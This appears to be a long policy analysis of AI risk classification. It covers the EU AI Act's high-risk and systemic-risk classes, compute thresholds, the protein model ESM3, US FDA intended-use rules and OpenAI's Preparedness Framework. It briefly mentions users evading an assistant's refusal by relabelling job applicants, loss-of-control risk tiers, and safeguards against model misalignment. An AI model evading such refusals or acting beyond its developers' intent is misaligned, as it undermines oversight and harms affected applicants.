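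A general-purpose assistant would still be high-risk if the provider's terms of service prohibited high-risk uses but its examples, product positioning or overall presentation promoted them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials. The Commission does not specify how detailed an exclusion must be. A sentence forbidding "any high-risk use under the AI Act" is clear to a lawyer but may not be concrete enough for an office manager who has never read Annex III.

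The Act had required guidelines by 2 February 2026, so the draft was already late. The Commission invited comments on it until 23 June. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note dated 20 November, the Commission had not adopted a final version by then. Paragraph 12 was therefore still a proposal.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* still expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark. A provider that disagreed with paragraph 12 could challenge it, but probably only after an authority had acted against its product.

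### Would almost every assistant be high-risk?

Providers can object that paragraph 12 would cover nearly every general assistant. A capable language model can score a loan applicant, mark an exam or compare job candidates, and any provider can foresee that customers will ask it to. If feasible and foreseeable uses count as intended ones, I(S) becomes almost as large as U(S), the set of all uses. Saturation would then return, and the provider of a general writing assistant would have to meet the same standard as the provider of a dedicated hiring tool.

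The Act's wording gives this objection some support. Article 3(12) refers to the specific context and conditions of use, which suggests that an intended purpose is narrower than a general offer to help with anything. Article 3(13) treats foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose as misuse, so a use is not intended just because it is foreseeable.

An amendment to the Act also supports the providers' case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to a provider if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not put adequate safeguards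 in place. Lawmakers thus made foreseeability a separate ground from intended purpose. They did not add a similar ground to the listed-use route, although they amended Article 6 in the same regulation.

The Commission can reasonably answer that paragraph 12 starts from the provider's own materials. A company that advertises an assistant "for any task at work" has described a purpose that includes ranking job applicants. Article 3(12) counts promotional material as evidence of intended purpose, so it is reasonable to take the claim literally. The remark about foreseeable uses can then help show what a broad claim includes, without turning every possible misuse into an intended use. The draft would be easier to defend if the Commission stated this reading explicitly.

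Otherwise, a provider could avoid the high-risk requirements by describing its product vaguely. If two companies sold the same model with the same ability to rank job applicants, the one that called its product a hiring tool would have to meet the requirements, and the one that called it a general-purpose assistant would not. The case against paragraph 12 is strong if the Commission means to classify systems by everything they can do, but much weaker if it means to hold providers to the uses they advertise.

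### Can a provider exclude high-risk uses?

Paragraph 12 also lets a provider keep its assistant out of the high-risk class by consistently excluding high-risk uses. Article 25 of the Act supports this reading, because it relieves a provider of some duties if the provider has clearly specified that others are not to change its system into a high-risk one.

However, paragraph 12, like the Council's earlier draft of the Act, would let a system's class depend partly on its provider's wording. Two assistants with identical abilities could fall into different classes because one company wrote better exclusions, which are a poor guide to how dangerous either assistant is. The requirement that a provider's materials all be consistent makes this harder to exploit, since a company must also give up the customers it might have won by advertising the excluded uses.

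### Does the user set the purpose?

Some would instead hold the user responsible, because a general assistant has no particular purpose until somebody gives it a task. On this view, an employer who decides to rank applicants with it has set the purpose and should answer for it. Article 25(1) of the Act partly supports this view by giving the provider's duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems.

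However, this does not settle who is responsible when the provider's materials already cover the use. If the provider advertised the assistant for ranking applicants, an employer who uses it that way has not changed its intended purpose. Article 25 applies once the original purpose is established, and paragraph 12 concerns what that purpose was. Together, they can make the provider responsible for the uses it promotes and users responsible for any new uses they add.

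It is less clear whether an ordinary request to an assistant changes the assistant's purpose. A company that builds a recruitment product on top of a chatbot clearly changes the chatbot's purpose, but a manager who pastes 40 job applications into a chatbot has not changed the software, and her employer may not know she did it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify this.

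Users who are given these duties may be unable to carry them out. An employer, for example, has no access to the training data and cannot examine the model's design. To address this, the Omnibus specifies that the original provider must give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. A provider that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover.

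But the European Union kept an exception for providers that have clearly specified that their systems are not to be changed into high-risk ones. A well-written exclusion can therefore keep the assistant out of the high-risk class and remove the provider's duty to hand over documents if a customer ignores the exclusion. Article 25(4) requires suppliers to agree in writing what help they will give to the provider of a high-risk system, but a supplier that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign. The customer would then owe evidence that it could not realistically produce, so it would be sensible to use a different product.

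### One office assistant under three sets of terms

Suppose a company sells an assistant that drafts letters, summarises documents and answers questions about files. An employer uploads 200 applications for an accounting job and asks for the ten best candidates in order. This use is listed in Annex III, which includes systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. But the assistant's class depends on the company's terms and marketing.

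| The company's terms and marketing | Is ranking applicants an intended use? | Class under paragraph 12 | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent: sold for any task at work, with no limits | Yes, because the broad description includes it | High-risk | The company |
| Disclaimer only: terms forbid high-risk uses, but adverts are aimed at recruiters | Yes, because the adverts promote it | High-risk | The company |
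| Enforced exclusion: all materials rule it out and the product refuses to do it | No | Not high-risk because of this use | Probably the employer, if it gets round the refusal |

Paragraph 12 makes the most difference when the company's terms don't mention recruitment. Without that paragraph, the company could argue that it never intended the assistant for recruitment and that the employer chose this use. Under paragraph 12, the omission counts against the company. A court might still prefer the company's reading, because the definition of intended purpose doesn't address omissions.

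The company with the disclaimer has a much weaker case. Article 3(12) counts promotional materials towards a system's intended purpose, so adverts showing a recruiter with a shortlist are direct evidence of what the company intends. An authority could find against the company on the Act alone, even if the Commission dropped paragraph 12.

To rely on an exclusion, the company would have to list recruitment as a forbidden use in its terms, instructions and technical documentation, and stop selling the assistant to recruiters for that purpose. It could also train the assistant to refuse to score, rank or shortlist applicants. Paragraph 12 concerns how the company presents the product and does not expressly require refusals, but they would help to show that the exclusion is real. The company would have to exclude the other uses in Annex III in the same way. If it excluded recruitment but kept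 advertising the assistant to schools for marking exams, the assistant would still be high-risk.

The employer might get around the refusal by describing the applicants as suppliers. That would be foreseeable misuse and would not change the company's class, though the employer would probably take on the provider's duties under Article 25. If many customers did this and the company knew, an authority might doubt that the exclusion was genuine. The draft does not specify how much of this misuse would invalidate the exclusion.

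This is circular safeguard credit, as with Boeing's reliance on pilots. Refusal training helps keep the assistant out of the high-risk class, and the company then does not have to meet the high-risk standard of evidence to show that the refusal works. The new ban on sexual images handles this better. A provider whose system could foreseeably generate such images must have safeguards that reliably prevent it. According to the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, these safeguards should demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider cannot rely on a statement that it intended something else.

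### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Under Article 6(3), a system with a purpose listed in Annex III can fall outside the high-risk class if it does not pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption applies if the system meets at least one of four conditions.

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting applications into one file format.
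- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as correcting the language of a finished interview report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An example is a check for whether a manager marked this year's applicants more harshly than last year's.
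- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating cover letters before a recruiter reads them.

These conditions describe a small role in a decision, so the office assistant could meet one of them if the company limited it to translation or formatting, but not while it ranks candidates. The Act also bars the exemption outright for any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants on their predicted suitability is profiling, and so is much of what recruiters would use an assistant for. In ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, Patrick Sullivan, a compliance executive at A-LIGN, says the bar "matters enormously for HR systems".

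The Mondaq summary reports that, in the Commission's view, human involvement does not affect a system's class because it cannot change what the system is for. The assistant's ranking of candidates does not become a preparatory task when a recruiter approves the shortlist. Human oversight is already required for high-risk systems, so the Commission does not let providers use it to avoid that classification.

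The draft guidelines would also stop providers from dividing a system into parts that each look harmless. For example, one component might extract each applicant's years of experience, another count qualifications, and a third add up the numbers and sort the list. Each might pass for a narrow procedural task, but together they rank people. If the combined purpose or joint outputs of several AI systems materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would treat them as one system. The same applies to agents (AI systems that take actions on their own) that coordinate for a high-risk purpose. The exemption would be easy to abuse without such a principle, but the principle has no binding force of its own because it comes from guidelines.

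### Who checks the provider's decision

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market, give the documents to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that the political agreement on the Omnibus reinstated the registration duty for systems that providers consider exempt, after proposals to drop it.

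The European Union no longer requires providers registering an exempt system to summarize why they consider it exempt or to list the member states where it is available. The public can still see the system's intended purpose and the condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider believes the system meets that condition. Authorities can request the full assessment, so the change mainly affects journalists, researchers and rejected applicants, who cannot.

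A provider that claims the exemption for a system with a purpose listed in Annex III has duties to document and register. A provider that excludes high-risk uses such as recruitment from the start has no exemption to claim and nothing to register. A translation tool for recruiters may therefore appear in the public database while a far more capable general assistant does not.

Which authority supervises an assistant depends on who built it. If one company or corporate group developed both the assistant and the underlying model, the Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the provider's only supervisor. The exceptions cover product-safety systems, critical infrastructure, some financial and law-enforcement systems, and the administration of justice, but not recruitment. If a company builds an assistant on somebody else's model, national authorities normally supervise it. They also supervise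 employers who use either kind of assistant, so a complaint about one ranked list could involve two authorities.

The AI Office can request documents, order access to systems, inspect premises and impose fines. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption to avoid the high-risk duties can also be fined. These checks happen after release. Even a provider that accepts the high-risk class for its recruitment tool can normally assess its own compliance, because among the listed uses only certain biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. Entering the class increases the evidence a provider must hold, but does not guarantee independent review before release.

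### When the duties apply

High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the listed-use route and from 2 August 2028 for those on the product route. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing that has since been updated, reports that as of October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development.

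Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. An office assistant on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for a while, even if its provider advertised it for ranking applicants. Assistants change often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant design changes. Replacing the underlying model might count, but adding a button probably would not. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

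### How US medical-device rules treat intended use

American law also defines medical devices by their intended use. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this from the maker's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Under its rules since 2021, a maker's knowledge that doctors use a product for an unapproved purpose is not enough by itself to show that the maker intended that use. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that, among other things, the clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. The general approach resembles the AI Act's, but the FDA has no direct equivalent of paragraph 12, which would treat a broad description as including regulated uses.

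In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested how well this approach fits chatbots. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 instructions based on the FDA's criteria for decision-support software that is not a device, then asked them for advice in clinical scenarios, including emergencies. Despite the instructions, both models readily gave the kind of advice the FDA would expect from a device. The models are now old, and the study measured their output, not their makers' intentions. But it shows that stating a purpose, even in the prompt, may not keep a general model within that purpose.

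In revised guidance in January 2026, the FDA relaxed part of its policy and said it would not enforce device requirements against some software that gives clinicians a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The statutory exemption still covers only software for health professionals, so it does not cover a chatbot that tells a patient with chest pain what to do. But the chatbot is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and a maker that sells a general assistant can say it has no such intention.

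## The EU systemic-risk class for general-purpose models

Besides the high-risk class, the AI Act has a class for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. Models fall into this class because of what they can do, whatever customers use them for, so a company cannot avoid it by narrowing its product's purpose. An office assistant can therefore be outside the high-risk class while the model underneath it is in the systemic-risk class.

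Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, including with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks at EU level, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Open-source providers of such models lose their exemptions from some of the paperwork. The Act has no level between or above these two.

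### How a model enters the class

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through the products built on the models.

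Under Article 51, a general-purpose model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For a model M, let G(M) mean that it is general-purpose, H(M) that it has high-impact capabilities, and D(M) that the Commission has designated it. The model is in the class if:

G(M) and [H(M) or D(M)]

The Act adds a presumption about H(M). If F(M) is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) used to train the model, then:

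F(M) > 10²⁵ means that H(M) is presumed true

The training-compute threshold is a total of 10²⁵ operations. Under *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, this total includes computation for the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size or quality of the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. They also include reach, such as 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Most of these criteria describe the model, and only the tools and user numbers give much information about its deployment context. None measures how severe the harm could be. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal critique of the class, adds that the Act does not specify how to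 weigh the criteria or whether a model must meet all of them.

### Why compute stands in for severity

The presumption depends on the inferences that more training computation, or compute, makes a model more capable and that a more capable model can do more serious harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute is attractive because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure, and because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Providers can also estimate it before training, because they have to budget for the chips. A test of dangerous skills needs at least a partly trained model, and the developer and the regulator may disagree about what the results mean.

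Reasonable evidence supports the first inference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates the compute behind undisclosed models from their scores on standard tests. For models whose compute it knew, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so scores and compute rise together, but loosely. For example, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

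The second inference is weaker. The tests measure abilities such as general knowledge and scientific reasoning, and a model may improve at those without becoming much more useful to a poisoner. Two models trained with the same compute may also have learned from different data. The European Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

### Errors on both sides of the line

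In spring 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably also below the training-compute threshold. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the compute they use while answering does not count as training compute.

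Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model acquires much of the larger one's skill for a fraction of the compute. The Act partly allows for this by counting the compute used to generate artificial training data. The European Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. But neither approach seems to cover a company that trains a small model on a rival's published answers.

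According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could use almost 10²⁵ more to retrain the model without taking on a provider's duties.

Other models exceed the threshold even though there is little reason to class them as systemic risks. Epoch AI suspects that the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 are among them. They can produce convincing fakes, which is a real harm, but they cannot write attack code or explain how to culture a pathogen. Older models can also stay in the class after newer ones overtake them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and was among the most advanced models then. It is far behind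 them now, so under the Act's definition it should no longer have high-impact capabilities, but the Act still presumes that it does.

The compute threshold is fixed, but the definition of the class is tied to the most advanced models, so the threshold will match the definition less and less well. The median projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has the compute of the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run's compute grows tenfold relative to any fixed threshold about every 18 months.

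### How many models are above the line

In 2025, Carey put the number of models above the EU's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations at about 25. Epoch AI later identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were at or above 10²⁵, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. Its list runs only to about the middle of 2025, and many of the estimates are speculative.

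*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Steady percentage growth from 33 models in mid-2025 to that range would give roughly 55 to 85 by the end of 2026. This crude interpolation counts models worldwide, some of which will never go on sale in the EU. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

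The class still separates large models from small ones. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ operations, and about a tenth of them were above the class's threshold of 10²⁵. But the class now includes nearly all the main models of the leading companies. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, so raising the threshold tenfold would return the class to roughly its mid-2025 size.

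The Commission has not made that change. The law as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission must adjust the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Regnier's comment in 2025 suggested that it was considering this. He mentioned that many models were already above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, and that DeepSeek had done well with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. In October 2025 the Commission's in-house research centre, the JRC (2025), released six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties but left the systemic-risk duties on their original timetable (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,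 2026).

### From notice to reassessment

If a company estimates on 1 March that a planned training run will take 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission without delay, and by 15 March at the latest, although the model does not exist yet. The two weeks start when the company knows that it will cross the compute threshold. The Commission expects the estimate to two significant figures, with a description of how the company arrived at it. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute in case the total exceeds it.

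When a company notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company bears the burden of proof. It should supply actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tools. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model is above the training-compute threshold, so a company whose model used 1.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations has a better chance of success than one whose model used 10²⁶.

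A company could instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model is still harmless. The Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for leaving the class. A company can cite refusal training or restricted access later, when it has to show how it has reduced the risk, but not to avoid that requirement. This rule prevents the circular safeguard credit that Boeing gave its pilots. The company has few other arguments, because the Act ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities it has already conceded.

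Sending arguments does not suspend the company's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the company a draft decision, hears its response and gives it access to the file. After a rejection, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the company. The company must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

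When a model is designated, the Commission has to make the case for including it in the class, rather than the provider having to make the case against. The Commission acts on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it must justify the decision by the criteria in Annex XIII. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives this right only to providers of designated models, so a company whose model entered the class through the compute presumption has no equivalent right under the article, even if the model becomes obsolete.

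As of December 2026, no provider appears to have said publicly that it has used the "exceptionally" route, and no decision on such a request appears to be public. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the class, subject to trade secrets, but no official list appears to be public either. The Commission says that its AI Office has received information from providers and discussed compliance with them since 2025. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Outsiders have to guess which models are in the class. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* infers from their size, technical advances and position at the frontier that two OpenAI models,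 Luna and Sol, belong in it.

### Should a protein model be in the class?

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, is available only through the developer's filtered service. Anyone can download the smallest, which has 1.4 billion.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests, and turning it into a weapon. They admit that these ratings are subjective and that nobody has tested them by measurement. They also cite researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add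 much to the real risk. Still, they conclude that the extra duties should apply to ESM3 but currently do not.

A model's risk matters only if the model is general-purpose, G(M), and it is unclear whether ESM3 is. The Act requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", without saying whether a model can be general within one science. The recitals can support either answer. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on a large amount of data, should count as general, which favours including ESM3. Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as its typical examples, which favours leaving it out. Recital 110 names biological weapons among the systemic risks, and Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input or output, which also favour including it.

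In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe, and a model that fails the test is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 fails the test because it generates proteins, and Qureshi and colleagues think the guidelines give it no clear way to qualify. That is slightly too strong, since ESM3 might qualify under the second exception. The Commission's examples are discouraging, though, because they exclude models of weather or physical systems that can do only a narrow set of tasks.

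There may be a problem with the compute as well. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations as the figure for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens (the units into which a model divides its data). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹

The smallest version would have needed about 165 passes through the data to reach the stated figure. The largest would have needed only two or three, so the figure is probably for that version. In that case, the version that anyone can download is probably below even the 10²³ threshold, and regulators could cover it only through the exception.

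The best reply to Qureshi and colleagues is that lawmakers built this class for models whose uses nobody can list, whereas ESM3's uses are fairly easy to list. Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences doesn't imply that a pure protein model is general-purpose, because a language model may also read DNA. If several tasks in one field were enough, a weather model that forecast storms, floods and frost would arguably count as general-purpose too. A tool that is dangerous in one field fits better under rules for that field. Qureshi and colleagues themselves suggest biotechnology legislation and the EU's export controls on goods with civilian and military uses.

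But the export controls do not currently list biological models, and they would do little about misuse inside the EU. Until another rule covers it, a narrow and dangerous model can fall outside both this class and the high-risk class. Qureshi and colleagues prefer that the Commission designate ESM3 now and revise its guidelines. Amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general would take longer, but the Commission would not have to treat protein design as a general capability.

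### Tiers that providers set for themselves

Providers in the class can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, or by other means that the Commission accepts as adequate. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Its safety chapter adds gradations that the Act lacks.

Signatories define "systemic risk tiers" for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define the tiers by what the model can do, though they may add other measures, such as its tendencies or estimated harm. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories then set out the safeguards needed at each tier and how they will decide, with a safety margin,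 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Code does not fix where a company's tiers begin. For cyberattacks, one company might put a model in its first tier if it helps beginners use known attacks, and in its second if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended networks on its own. Another company might start its first tier at that higher level. A model that helps beginners but cannot find unknown flaws would then be in the first tier at one company and below the lowest tier at the other, while the law puts it in a single class.

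The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who inside the company is responsible for managing these risks. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. They must describe these assignments in their safety frameworks under the Code. This should make it less likely that nobody is responsible for a bad decision about a tier, although the company that benefits from a lower tier assigns all these roles.

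### Uncertainty written into the law

Carey objects to this delegation. While the Code was still in draft, he argued that companies would have a large part in defining the risks they create and would favour risks that engineers can measure. As evidence, he noted that the drafters had moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that providers must consider to a list of optional ones.

His broader complaint is that the class "institutionalises" uncertainty. Lawmakers did not know how dangerous these models were, and he thinks they made that ignorance a permanent part of the law. The class depends on matching the most advanced models, whatever those are. Recital 111 states that people may understand a model's full abilities better only after its release, and any new threshold will be based on older models. Carey compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant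 to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned whether catching the large fish was any better for the stock, but the rules based on the earlier science were already law.

Much of Carey's criticism is fair, particularly of the threshold, which doesn't identify the harm the EU fears from a given model. He is less convincing when he suggests that a model below the threshold could pose a systemic risk if a company built it into critical infrastructure, because the Act already lists safety components of critical infrastructure among its high-risk uses.

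The case for a crude rule is that entering the class obliges a company to investigate its model, and does not ban it. A mistake in that direction is fairly cheap. Suppose that the duties cost C, that the model has a probability p of causing harm worth L, and that the duties prevent a fraction r of that harm. They are worth imposing if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that the duties cost €5 million, the harm would cost €10 billion, and the share prevented, r, is 10%. The duties are then worth their cost if the probability of harm, p, exceeds only 0.5%. A regulator that cannot yet tell a model with a 0.1% probability of harm from one with a 5% probability may reasonably put both in the class and learn more from the evaluations. The argument fails if the duties become mere paperwork, because r then falls towards zero.

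A training compute threshold also saves the regulator work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, with just over 40 in its safety unit. If 55 or more models are above the threshold, the unit has less than one person for each. It could not examine every new model to decide which ones deserve attention, but it can read the compute figure in a provider's notification. A provider cannot lower that figure by training its model to do badly on tests, and a false figure would have to be consistent with the provider's records of chips and electricity.

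The compute threshold helps least with systemic-risk models that fall below it, because their providers don't have to report a compute figure. The Commission has to find these models itself or wait for an alert from the scientific panel, and its small staff then has to justify classifying them under Annex XIII.

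## OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels

The EU's Code of Practice lets companies define their own risk tiers, which OpenAI was doing before the Code existed. OpenAI has graded its models under its Preparedness Framework since December 2023. The EU presumes a model is dangerous based on the computation used to train it, whereas OpenAI tests what the model can do. It tests only for a few kinds of very large harm, so the many uses of a general-purpose model don't push every model into the top class.

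### Which harms count

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A fraud that costs pensioners $50 million and a wrong dose that kills one patient both fall below this threshold. OpenAI has other policies and safeguards for harms of that size, but they do not affect a model's capability level.

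OpenAI then applies five criteria to decide which dangerous abilities to track:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario reaches the floor.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale and cost and with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
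- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

Three areas currently meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). The telephone, which the worst-case rule puts in the top class, would fail the "net new" criterion because plotters already had telephones in 2021.

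OpenAI assigns a model a separate level in each area and does not combine the levels into one overall class. A model can be Critical in cybersecurity and lower in biology, with different safeguards for each. Finding a new everyday use for the model does not change its levels.

The "measurable" criterion leaves one of the gravest hazards without a severity class. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, which are good reasons to think the risk is smaller.

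### The two thresholds

A model is High in an area if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It is Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. The table gives the thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and a hardened target is one with strong defences.

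| Area and level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited use of 2021 tools | Strong security controls; strong safeguards against misuse before release |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US government's gravest class; or, with equipment, complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard; work on public policy and pandemic preparedness |
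| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Strong security controls; strong safeguards against misuse for release; strong safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use; work on cyberdefence |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | With tools but no human help, find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems in real use; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

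Security controls protect the model from theft. Safeguards against misuse include refusal training, monitoring and limits on access. Safeguards against misalignment address harmful actions by the model that its developers did not intend, for example by restricting the tools it can use. Among the High levels, only cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment. A model that is High in self-improvement needs only strong security controls.

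For the biology threshold, OpenAI compares models with a fixed baseline of tools available in 2021. If it instead compared each new model with the previous one, a series of small improvements could take its models from harmless to dangerous without any step counting as significant uplift.

OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful" help or say how many systems count as "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the 2025 version "clearly better" than its predecessor but "underspecified". The post expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and objects that OpenAI generally gives no level of assurance for its safeguards. Aviation regulators attach a probability to each severity class, whereas OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody can measure a comparable failure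 rate against attackers who keep changing their methods, but without a number, the company decides how much evidence is sufficient.

### How a model gets its level

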